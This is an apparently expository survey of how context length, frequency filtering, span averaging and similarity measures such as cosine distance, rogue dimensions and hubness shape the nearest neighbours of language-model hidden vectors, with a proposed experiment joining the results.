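Shortening tests how far back information comes from, while filtering tests how long it lasts. A text usually stays in one language, and a few words are enough to recognise it, so information about the language is slow and short-range. A pronoun may refer to someone last named 300 tokens earlier, and if the reference matters only at the pronoun, information about it is fast and long-range.

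### How recurrent models use distant words

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network, on articles from *The Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia. They then altered the text the networks read before making a prediction and measured how much worse the predictions became.

On news text, perplexity was about 1% higher when the network was given only the last 150 tokens than when it was given everything before the predicted word. On Wikipedia, the same increase occurred with the last 250 tokens. The network needed only the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner, about 50 to predict a frequent word, and more than 200 to predict an infrequent one.

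Khandelwal and colleagues then rearranged parts of a 300-token context. Shuffling a block of 20 tokens made predictions much worse if the block came directly before the predicted word, but had far less effect if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant tokens with random text from the training set made predictions worse, so the network was using the distant words but not their order.

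The effect of deleting distant words also depended on the kind of word. When Khandelwal and colleagues deleted all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back, perplexity rose by about 65%, compared with 17% when they deleted the same number of tokens at random. Deleting the function words, such as prepositions and determiners, raised it by about 15%, not much different from random deletion. More than 20 tokens back, only deleting content words still had a sizeable effect.

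Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the network represents distant text as little more than a rough topic. This resembles the effect of a wide training window on word vectors, and it suggests that a longer context should make a vector's neighbours more topical. However, the experiment measured only predictions, not neighbours. The network had also never seen shuffled or shortened text in training, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the harm. That makes the increases hard to interpret, but it strengthens the finding that distant word order has no effect, because unfamiliar input could only have made the predictions worse.

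Distant text may also affect only part of a vector. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) swapped and shuffled earlier text to measure how far back each LSTM unit depends on context. Previous work had suggested that few units respond to long-range dependencies. If so, distant text would barely affect the similarity between whole vectors, even if the network used that text well.

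### Truncated contexts in a transformer

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tested how distant text affects the vectors themselves in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They had noticed, while studying how models recall facts about people, that early layers mostly combine the tokens of a name such as "Michael Jordan" and respond little to the words before it. They suspected that early layers, roughly the first 10% to 20%, specialise in nearby tokens in general, and that later layers bring in text more than about ten tokens back.

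They took prompts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and recorded the residual stream at a token with the full context and again with only the most recent tokens. They compared the two at each layer ℓ by mean-centred cosine similarity:

c_ℓ = cos(h_ℓ(full) − μ_ℓ, h_ℓ(short) − μ_ℓ)

Here μ_ℓ is the average residual stream over all tokens. Without this subtraction, a component common to all the vectors can make unrelated ones look similar. If early layers use only nearby tokens, c_ℓ should be close to 1 there and fall in later layers.

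With a context of five tokens, the median similarity was significantly higher in early layers than in later ones, but it was below 1 even in the early layers. It fell fairly gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again at the final layer. With ten tokens, it was still usually not close to 1. Google DeepMind's team therefore describe the specialisation as soft. They suggest squaring the cosine to interpret it. If a vector holds 100 independent pieces of information, a cosine of 0.9 means the two versions share about 81 of them.

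Nearby tokens affect the current token's vector from the first layer. When the team gave the model only the current token and the marker that begins a text, similarity to the full-context vector was much lower than with five tokens, even just after layer 0. The team ran this test because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so the current token's starting vector might have dominated in early layers and kept similarity high even when other tokens were removed.

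Many tokens also had much lower similarity than the median, mainly punctuation marks and common words such as "of" and "which". With a context of ten tokens, similarity just after layer 0 was extremely high for other alphabetic tokens, including word fragments, but lower for common words and substantially lower for punctuation.

The team offer several possible reasons. The model must join a fragment to its neighbours before the fragment is of much use, but it can start relating a comma to distant text at once. Commas may also summarise the clause before them, which is sometimes longer than ten tokens. The cause could be different for full stops and line breaks, which models sometimes give unusually long vectors near the beginning of an input. These vectors serve as a default target for attention. Cutting the context moves an ordinary full stop close to the beginning, where the model may give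 it such a vector.

Simple truncation changes a token's position as well as its context. A researcher can avoid changing the position by keeping the whole text and blocking attention to the earlier tokens. The block has to apply at every position and every layer, because if it applied only at the final token, the tokens just before it would still carry information from the blocked text.

A commenter on the post objected that the curves give no evidence that different layers handle different ranges. The curve for ten tokens falls mainly in the early layers, which suggests that text more than ten tokens back has most of its effect there, but the curves for shorter contexts fall in the same layers.

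The authors replied that five and ten tokens are both short-range, since they usually lie within one sentence. They claimed that early layers make less use of text around 100 tokens back, and roughly parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader then asked why the graph did not include longer contexts.

The curves do not rule out this objection, because cutting a context to ten tokens removes everything further back, whether it is 11 tokens away or 1,000. The early fall could come entirely from losing the previous sentence or two. A curve for contexts cut to the last 100 tokens would help to settle the question. If early layers make little use of text further back than that, the curve should stay close to 1 in those layers and fall only in later ones.

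*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the vectors of Llama 3.2 1B hold after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. At each layer, the amount grew with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. This fits the idea that deeper layers draw on longer stretches of text. But the study compared average amounts of information at different positions, so it doesn't show what any one vector would lose without its distant context.

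These figures don't determine how a neighbour list changes. A cosine of 0.9 between the full-context and shortened-context vectors corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If a stored passage has a cosine of 0.7 with the full-context vector, an angle of about 46 degrees, its angle with the shortened-context vector could be anywhere from about 20 to 71 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine between 0.94 and 0.32. The neighbour list could therefore stay the same or change completely. Conversely, if shortening the context rotated the query and all the stored vectors in the same way, the neighbours would stay the same even if the vectors changed a lot.

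### Contexts of several thousand tokens

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, kept the nearby text in place and shuffled the tokens before it. They then compared the vectors h and h′ of the same nearby token after the original and the shuffled text. Their score is

average of cos(h, h′) − A

where A is the average cosine between vectors of different tokens. The correction matters because a cosine of 0.95 indicates a close match if unrelated vectors average 0.3, but not if they average 0.99. The scores would be 0.65 and −0.04. A high score means that shuffling changed the vector little, and a low score that the vector depended on the order of the earlier text.

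Sun and Hsieh trained six models of about 500 million parameters, each with a different design, and also tested four Llama models. They used artificial sequences and 100 public-domain books. In a standard transformer, the score fell from layer to layer, so deeper vectors depended more on the structure of the earlier text.

To find which parts of the earlier text influenced the score, Sun and Hsieh shuffled that text from the beginning and extended the shuffled part step by step towards the tested tokens. In fully recurrent models, the score hardly changed until the shuffled part came close to those tokens, and then dropped sharply. The Llama 3.1 models showed much the same pattern. In models that combine recurrence with attention, the score declined steadily, which suggests that these models drew on the whole text. Sun and Hsieh suspect that the Llama models had seen these or similar books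 in training and could predict them well without the distant text.

Some transformers scored low on texts longer than those in their training, whichever part of the text had changed. Sun and Hsieh attribute these low scores to noise from the distant text, so a low score isn't always a good sign. In a neighbour search, such a model could return different passages after a change in the distant text even if it had learned nothing useful from that text.

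A high score doesn't show that a model ignores distant text either. Shuffling keeps the same words, so a model that recognises the text's topic could still produce almost the same vector. The 2018 results would predict this, since changing the order of distant words had no effect but changing the words themselves did. To find out whether distant text makes neighbours more topical, a researcher would have to replace that text with text on another subject.

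A short context is enough for most next-word predictions. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters texts of up to 7,000 tokens and looked for the shortest context that still led to the correct next token. To shorten the context, they blocked attention to the earlier text and kept the tokens' positions unchanged. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. These were relatively easy cases, because the study included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context.

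Near the output, contexts with the same predictions have the same vectors. Many last-layer neighbours may still change after about 100 tokens, because a model can keep the same first choice while the probabilities of other words change. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole set of probabilities to stay nearly the same, rather than only the first choice, many more cases needed a long context, and some needed almost the entire text.

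The next word also affects how much distant text helps. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the context at starting lengths ranging from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and predictions of nouns and adjectives improved most. Neighbour lists taken just before a noun may therefore depend more on distant text than those taken just before a preposition. A study that averages over all positions could miss this difference, because the many positions where nearby text is enough would outweigh the rest.

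### Filtering by rate of change

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, borrowed a method from audio processing. They treated each coordinate of BERT's vectors as a signal that rises and falls across the text, and split it into waves of different frequencies. The tool for this is the discrete cosine transform. For a coordinate with values x₀ to x_{N−1} over N tokens, the weight of wave k is

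f_k = Σ x_n cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k], for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

where the sum runs over the tokens n. Wave 0 is flat, so its weight depends only on the average of the coordinate. Higher values of k correspond to faster waves. To filter the signal, Tamkin and colleagues set some weights to zero and reversed the transform.

For example, a coordinate might have the values 5, 3, 5, 3 over four tokens. Keeping only wave 0 gives 4, 4, 4, 4, and removing only wave 0 gives 1, −1, 1, −1. These two sequences add up to the original.

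BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and Tamkin and colleagues divided the 512 waves into five bands.

| Band | Waves k | Intended scale | Tokens per cycle, as published | Tokens per cycle, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | word | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | clause | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Mid | 9–33 | sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Low | 0–1 | document | 256 or more | 1,024 or more |

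The last two columns disagree because the published lengths appear to contain an error. Wave k completes k/2 cycles over the text, so one cycle takes 2N/k tokens. For k = 8 and N = 512, that is 128 tokens, but Tamkin and colleagues give 32. The mistake doesn't affect the order of the bands or any of the accuracies below, but it means the "sentence" band contains changes over longer stretches than most sentences.

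Tamkin and colleagues trained a probe on each band for three tasks. The high band worked best for identifying a word's part of speech, though not as well as the unfiltered vectors. The middle band worked best for classifying dialogue acts, such as apologies, and about equalled the unfiltered vectors. The low band worked best for identifying the topic of newsgroup posts, and did clearly better than the unfiltered vectors. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a probe to predict masked words, BERT's original task. The results across the bands were most like those for part of speech, so predicting masked words depends mainly on local information.

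The gain for topic has two possible explanations. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fast changes in the unfiltered vectors interfere with the task. The other explanation is that the probe had to name the topic of a whole post from a single token's vector, and the low-band filter mixes information from all the other tokens into that vector. In a post on spaceflight, the vector for "the" may contain little information about the topic until it also includes an average over words like "orbit" and "shuttle". The gain therefore doesn't show that each original vector already held that much information about the topic.

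The same filters can be built into a model. Tamkin and colleagues divided the 768 coordinates of BERT's last layer into five groups and allowed each group to vary only within one band. They call this a prism layer. They continued training the model on masked words and gave an ordinary BERT the same additional training for comparison.

| Task | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
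| Dialogue acts | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The new vectors were much better for topic and only slightly worse for part of speech. Some of the improvement again comes from mixing tokens, which the prism layer also does. In a separate test, Tamkin and colleagues masked 100 consecutive tokens, so the model had to predict most of them without any nearby text. The prism model gave the correct words higher probabilities than ordinary BERT did, so it was better at using distant words.

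*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) replaced the five fixed bands with a filter that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every wave. The paper confirmed the earlier results for topic and part of speech on English text. Accuracy on topic was 41.3% without a filter, 71.2% with the fixed low band and 72.1% with the learned filter. For part of speech, the learned filter reached 95.9%, 0.1 points above the unfiltered vectors and 5.2 above the best fixed band. This filter gave most weight to fast waves but also kept some slow ones, presumably because some words are ambiguous without the rest of the sentence.

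They then trained filters for seven tasks in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, using a multilingual version of BERT. Filters for the same task overlapped by 94% to 98% between languages. Filtering hardly changed average accuracy for part of speech, but raised it from 27.1% to 37.2% for topic and from 57.4% to 64.3% for sentiment.

The filters for topic and sentiment were almost identical, so a slow filter can't isolate topic. It keeps everything that stays constant through a text, including sentiment and probably the author's style.

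### Filtered vectors in a neighbour search

These studies used probes and did not look at neighbours, but filtering should affect neighbours strongly too. If the query vector is q = q_slow + q_fast and a stored vector is v = v_slow + v_fast, their dot product is

q · v = q_slow · v_slow + q_fast · v_fast + q_slow · v_fast + q_fast · v_slow

Searching with only the slow parts keeps only the first term, so a property that was previously too weak to affect the neighbour list can now dominate it.

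A low-band filter makes all the vectors from one document nearly the same, so a token's nearest neighbours will be other tokens from its own document unless the search excludes them. Because the cosine transform uses the whole text, each filtered vector also includes information from later tokens, even in a model that processes text from left to right.

Newer methods separate long-range from short-range information with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Standard versions treat each token separately. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained 20% of the features to have similar values on adjacent tokens and did not constrain the rest in this way. *Priors in Time* (2025) instead splits each hidden representation into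 a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

Bhalla and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of exam questions and plotted their features with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The steady features formed groups by subject and by question, while the others grouped more by part of speech. The plot is closer to a neighbour list than a probe is. But 20 tokens from one question are bound to have similar steady features, because training rewarded that similarity, so the grouping of different questions from the same subject is better evidence.

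Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how slow each feature should be. At token t, a feature's stored value is

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

where a_t is what the current token contributes and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99, a contribution shrinks to half after about 69 tokens, and with λ = 0 it is gone at the next one. Unlike the cosine transform, this rule looks only backwards.

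Most features were fast. In a t-SNE plot, the slowest 1% grouped exam questions by subject more clearly than the original hidden representations did. New contributions to slow features were more common than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, which fits the Google DeepMind finding that the vectors of punctuation marks depend more on distant text.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model can use this information. They showed Gemma 2 2B records of an AI agent's work and asked it whether an earlier passage contained a malicious instruction. Pushing the hidden representation along slow-feature directions changed the model's answer, even when the passage was hundreds of tokens back.

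### Averaging over a span

The simplest slow filter keeps only wave 0, which is the same as averaging over the whole text. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used averages in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* to test whether a model's vectors contain the genre of a passage. One model wrote texts from 669 prompts. Another divided them into passages, mostly about a paragraph long, and labelled each passage as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then reviewed the labels. The researchers averaged Mistral 7B's vectors over each passage and trained several kinds of probe on the averages.

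The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed or wrongly labelled passages. On web pages in eight categories, such as news reports and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. Probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights did worse on both sets. A random network's vectors still carry information about which words are in a passage, so training must have added something.

The lower score on web pages may be more realistic, because genres in generated text are probably more distinct than on the web, and code is easy to recognise. The probes could also rely on topic, since sports reports differ from other news in subject as well as form. Without a comparison with single-token vectors, it's unclear how much the averaging helped.

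Two studies have measured the effect of averaging on neighbours. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) ran English sentences from novels and their Italian translations through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They found each English sentence's nearest neighbour among the other English sentences, then checked how close the translations of those two sentences were, relative to the other Italian sentences. They measured this with information imbalance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for unrelated neighbour lists.

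If the vectors represented only meaning, the English and Italian neighbours would be the same. The match was best in the middle layers. There, the last token alone gave the worst match, and averaging over more tokens kept improving it, so neighbours depended more on meaning when the average covered a longer span. Shuffling the pairs gave an imbalance of 1 at every layer, so chance doesn't explain the match.

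Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, applied a similar measure to syntax. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They used English paraphrases to study meaning. On their scale, 1 means nearest neighbours match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

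They represented each sentence either by averaging its last few token vectors or by joining them end to end, which preserves their order. For pairs with the same syntax, the joined vectors scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging lowered these scores at every layer, but they stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging raised the scores, probably because paraphrases often change the word order, while sentences with the same syntax share it.

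These neighbours were whole sentences, and the spans were only six tokens long for syntax and three for meaning. The joined and averaged vectors covered the same tokens, so the 2026 comparison shows the effect of discarding token order, not of adding text. Averaging over a page might also favour topic, but neither study tested spans that long.

### A test that would join these results

The experiments so far suggest that models get syntax mainly from nearby text and topic mainly from distant text. Most of the evidence comes from predictions, probes and cosine similarities between two versions of the same vector. A direct test would compute the vector for the same query with several context lengths and score how well its neighbours match the query in syntax, topic and author.

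1. Choose a collection in which each author writes on several topics and each topic has several authors. Label every passage with both, and every token with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words.
2. Select several thousand tokens with at least 1,000 tokens before them. Compute each one's vector from the last 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 tokens, with positions unchanged.
3. For each length, search only among vectors with the same context length, and exclude passages from the query's own document.
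4. Count how many of the ten nearest neighbours match the query in syntax, topic and author, and compare each share with its base rate.
5. Repeat the search at several layers, and again after replacing the distant text with text on another topic or by another author.

The lengths have to match in step 3 because context length may itself affect similarity. If the query had five tokens of context and the stored vectors had up to 1,000, the search might tend to return tokens near the beginning of a text, regardless of their topic or syntax.

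Topic can inflate the author score. If someone writes mostly about chess, their passages will often be each other's nearest neighbours even if the model has learned nothing about style. The test should therefore count author matches only among passages on other topics, and calculate the base rate from those passages alone. It should also report separate results for neighbours that share the query's next word, because a longer context changes the model's predictions as well as its information about the topic.

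If the 2018 findings hold for the neighbours of transformer vectors, the topic score should keep rising up to several hundred tokens, while the syntax score should change little after the first 20 or so. If the syntax score fell, a probe on the same vectors could show whether they had lost syntactic information or passages on the same topic had taken up more of the ten places in the neighbour list.

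No published study seems to have run the whole test. The two studies by Acevedo and colleagues come closest because they measure neighbours, and one compares syntax with meaning, but they vary the averaging rather than the context length. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) tracks the neighbours of individual tokens by part of speech, but it compares layers and always gives the model the full text. In two models that read from left to right, the neighbours of prepositions, pronouns and determiners changed most in the middle layers, while those of proper names stayed fairly stable.

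*BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) varied the amount of text on each side of selected words in transcripts of spoken English. It computed BERT's vectors for these words and sorted each word's vectors into clusters. The clusters were least distinct with about 4 tokens on each side and most distinct with about 40, but distinctness alone can't show whether they reflect syntax, topic or speaker.

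The closest evidence on authorship comes from models trained to match passages by the same person. In *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024), one such model's accuracy rose from 82.3% on two-sentence spans to 90.8% on eight-sentence spans. The accuracy of a search that compared only shared words rose more than twice as much, from 60.2% to 78.2%. If author matches also increased with context length in the proposed test, much of the increase could come from repeated vocabulary, so the test would need a word-overlap search as a baseline at every length.

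## How the distance measure shapes the list, 2019 to 2025

The formula that scores similarity also affects every neighbour list. Most of the searches described so far used cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. Both formulas add up one number per coordinate, so a few coordinates with very large values can decide which passages come first.

### Anisotropy

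To judge whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high, a researcher must know the typical score for unrelated words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this for BERT, GPT-2 and a recurrent model called ELMo by averaging the cosine over randomly chosen pairs of word occurrences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. The measured average was above 0 in almost every layer of the three models, and usually higher in upper layers. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12.

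This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh describes the vectors as lying in a narrow cone and corrects for anisotropy by subtracting the random-pair average from each similarity score. Sun and Hsieh later did the same. The subtraction makes scores easier to interpret, but it can't change a neighbour list because it lowers every score in a layer by the same amount.

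A component that all the vectors share can produce high averages by itself. Suppose each vector is the sum of the collection's mean μ and a deviation of its own, and the deviations are unrelated to each other and r times as long as μ. The dot product of two vectors is then about ‖μ‖², and the squared length of each is about (1 + r²)‖μ‖², so their cosine is about

1 / (1 + r²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the lengths needed to check this, using one average vector for each word type. In GPT-2, r is about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. These values predict cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh measured.

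Newer models are no less anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average of 0.99 for random pairs in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which keeps a running state instead of using attention.

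### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the anisotropy in four transformers to a few coordinates. They split cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The term for coordinate i is its contribution to the cosine score. Each coordinate's share is its average term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, divided by the average cosine. With 768 coordinates, an equal share would be 0.13%.

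| Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after removing that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.308 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is about 70 times the typical sum of the squares of the other 767.

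A large share of the average doesn't prove that a coordinate decides which items are neighbours. If it had the same value for every token, it would push all the scores towards 1 but have much less effect on their order. A coordinate that averages 0 but varies widely could decide the order without raising the average. For the test in the last column of the table, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest coordinate, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and calculated r², the proportion of the variance in the original scores that the new scores explain. In BERT's layer 11, the other 767 coordinates explained less than 5% of the variance. In GPT-2's layer 12, r² was still 0.819 without the largest coordinate, but 0.232 without the largest three.

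Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the most variance reduced r² for the distances to 0.002.

The average cosine is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes it from a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over all directions. Subtracting the same vector from every item changes the average cosine but not the spread of the variance, and uneven variance is the greater risk to a neighbour list.

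A small example shows how one coordinate can reverse a ranking. Take a query q and two stored vectors, a and b:

q = (10, 1, 0), a = (10, 0, 1), b = (4, 2, 0)

The cosine of q and a is 100/101, or 0.990, all of it from the first coordinate. The cosine of q and b is 0.935, with 0.890 from the first coordinate, so the list puts a first. Without the first coordinate, q is (1, 0), a is (0, 1) and b is (2, 0). The cosine of q and b is then 1, and the cosine of q and a is 0, so b comes first. If the first coordinate held the token's position in the text and the other two held its topic, the original list would be ordered by position rather than topic.

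Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of rogue dimensions depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A search with a first token as the query will therefore mostly return other first tokens, whatever the words are.

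This also suggests that r² may overstate how much a rogue dimension distorts an ordinary list. If the dimension has an unusual value for full stops and first tokens but a nearly constant one for everything else, pairs that include those tokens could account for much of the variance. Removing the dimension might then change the list only a little for a query in the middle of a sentence. The overlap between the lists made with and without the dimension would measure this directly.

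Rogue dimensions can also distort conclusions about whole layers. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2's last layer, two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than two random words, which suggests that the layer retains little about word identity. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement without the five largest coordinates. In every layer of every model, the average cosine for random pairs was then at most 0.25, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words.

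### Whether the model uses them

If rogue dimensions dominated the model's output as they dominate the cosine, a list based on them would still say something important about the model. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation, which means setting a coordinate to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P′(y)]

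where P(y) is the original probability of word y, P′(y) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if nothing changes. They did this for every coordinate in the last four layers of each model, over 10,000 predictions.

Removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on the models' predictions. A neighbour list from GPT-2's last layer can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that barely affect the model's next-word predictions. The mismatch between the coordinates' influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT.

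Ablating a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than ablating an ordinary coordinate did, so the test doesn't show that rogue dimensions are useless. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) also cites an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that removing outlier dimensions from BERT harmed the model. The findings are compatible, because a coordinate can matter more than any other single coordinate and still have a small effect compared with the other 767 combined. The layer may matter too, since a change in the final layer can't disrupt later ones.

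### Hubs and the concentration of distances

Some items appear in far more neighbour lists than others, and these hubs can mislead a reader even if no single coordinate dominates. The standard measure is the k-occurrence of an item x, written N_k(x), which is the number of other items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. A collection of n items has n lists with k places each, so the average k-occurrence is always k, and the more places hubs fill, the fewer are left for other items. *scikit-hubness* (2019) uses the term "antihubs" for items that appear in no lists. A reader who queries with passages from the collection will never see an antihub, however relevant it is.

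Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, examined a collection of newsgroup posts, 268 of which were blank. With ten neighbours per list, 252 of the blank posts appeared in no list, while ten were hubs that appeared in more than 100 lists each. These hubs contained no text, so their place in the lists could not reflect similarity in meaning.

Hubs often arise because distances behave differently in high dimensions. If two points have d coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With 3 coordinates, the squared distance is 6 give or take 4.9, so some pairs are very close and others far apart. With 300 coordinates, it is 600 give or take 49, so nearly all unsquared distances are between 22 and 27. This effect is called the concentration of distances.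 *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) reports a simulation with 300 coordinates in which none of 10,000 distances was below 20.

When no item is really close to the query, small advantages decide the list. In the same example, the average squared distance from a random point to a fixed point x is

d + ‖x‖²

so a point slightly nearer the centre is slightly nearer to everything. With few dimensions this hardly matters, because most queries have other points right beside them. With hundreds of dimensions they don't, and the central point enters list after list. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) gives a mathematical argument for this effect in normally distributed data.

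Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it might seem immune. But when all the vectors share a long mean μ,

1 − cos(q, v) ≈ ‖q′ − v′‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

where q′ and v′ are the parts of q and v at right angles to μ. Ranking by cosine is then almost the same as ranking by Euclidean distance between these parts, so items near the average regain their advantage. Anisotropy can therefore produce hubs in a cosine search, and subtracting the mean should remove some of them.

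### Useful hubs and nuisance hubs

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. They used Cheng and colleagues' 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed source, 50,000 from each. They set k to 10 and counted an item as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100, ten times the average.

Nielsen and colleagues first treated next-word prediction as a kind of neighbour search, in which a passage's ten neighbours are the ten tokens the model thinks most likely to come next. They proved that distances don't concentrate in this search unless the model gives all tokens almost equal probability. Yet every model had about 500 hubs, and each model's largest hub appeared in the neighbour lists of 11,000 to 19,000 passages.

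These hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, which often do come next. On the mixed collection, Pythia's first choice was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't, so suppressing the hubs would remove many correct predictions. The hubs also changed with the text. A hub's k-occurrence in the mixed collection correlated at 0.71 with its frequency there, but at only 0.25 with its frequency in books.

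Comparisons between hidden representations gave a different result. The query and the stored items were both passages, each represented by its last token's vector in the last layer. The table shows results for vectors scaled to length 1, for which Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking. The ranges in the table cover the three collections.

| Model | Hubs among 50,000 passages | Largest k-occurrence in any collection |
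|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180–189 | 707 |
| Mistral | 139–237 | 596 |
| Pythia | 108–156 | 455 |
| OLMo | 25–76 | 239 |
| Llama 3 | 34–52 | 211 |

Without the scaling, some models had many more hubs. Pythia's hub count on the mixed collection rose from 156 to 404, and Mistral's largest k-occurrence there rose from 596 to 2,723. The results for OPT and OLMo barely changed.

Nielsen and colleagues call these nuisance hubs because they appear in the lists of passages with unrelated meanings. One Mistral hub is a garbled passage that reads like machine-made spam. By unscaled Euclidean distance, it is among the ten nearest neighbours of both a passage about smartphones and one about honey.

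Hubs take up a modest share of the lists. In the worst case, Mistral on Wikipedia, 237 hubs appear in an average of 146 lists each, filling about 34,600 of the 500,000 places, or 7%. In the best case, OLMo on Wikipedia, the share is 0.6%. A list of ten therefore contains, on average, between 0.06 and 0.7 hubs, although items just below the threshold of 100 could add to the problem. A reader of a single list may see no hub, but someone who reads fifty lists will probably see the same few passages several times and could mistake them for a theme.

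Some of these hubs may also be less arbitrary than they look. One OLMo hub breaks off after "The" at the start of a sentence. Three passages that have it as a neighbour concern unrelated topics (a class project, an aviation podcast and a man who is owed a bonus), but each breaks off where a noun should follow. The vectors come from the last layer, where similar predictions produce similar vectors, so a passage that almost any noun could continue might be a reasonable neighbour for many others. Nielsen and colleagues judged the hubs by meaning, which doesn't test whether they share predictions with their neighbours.

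Hubs of this kind must depend on how training arranges the vectors, and not only on the number of dimensions. On the mixed collection, Pythia had none after 512 training steps, 71 after 4,000 and 183 after 16,000, although its vectors had the same number of dimensions throughout.

### What each remedy removes

Researchers have proposed several corrections, and each removes something different.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still distort the list |
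|---|---|---|
| Centring | The average vector | Coordinates or directions with very large variance |
| Standardising | The average vector, and differences in variance between coordinates | Noise in coordinates that hardly varied before |
| Removing top principal components | The average vector, and the directions with the most variance | The directions with the next most variance |
| Ranking the coordinates | The size of the values, but not their order within a vector | Rogue dimensions that always rank first or last |
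| Hub correction | The advantage of items that are close to everything | A property that dominates similarity for all items alike |

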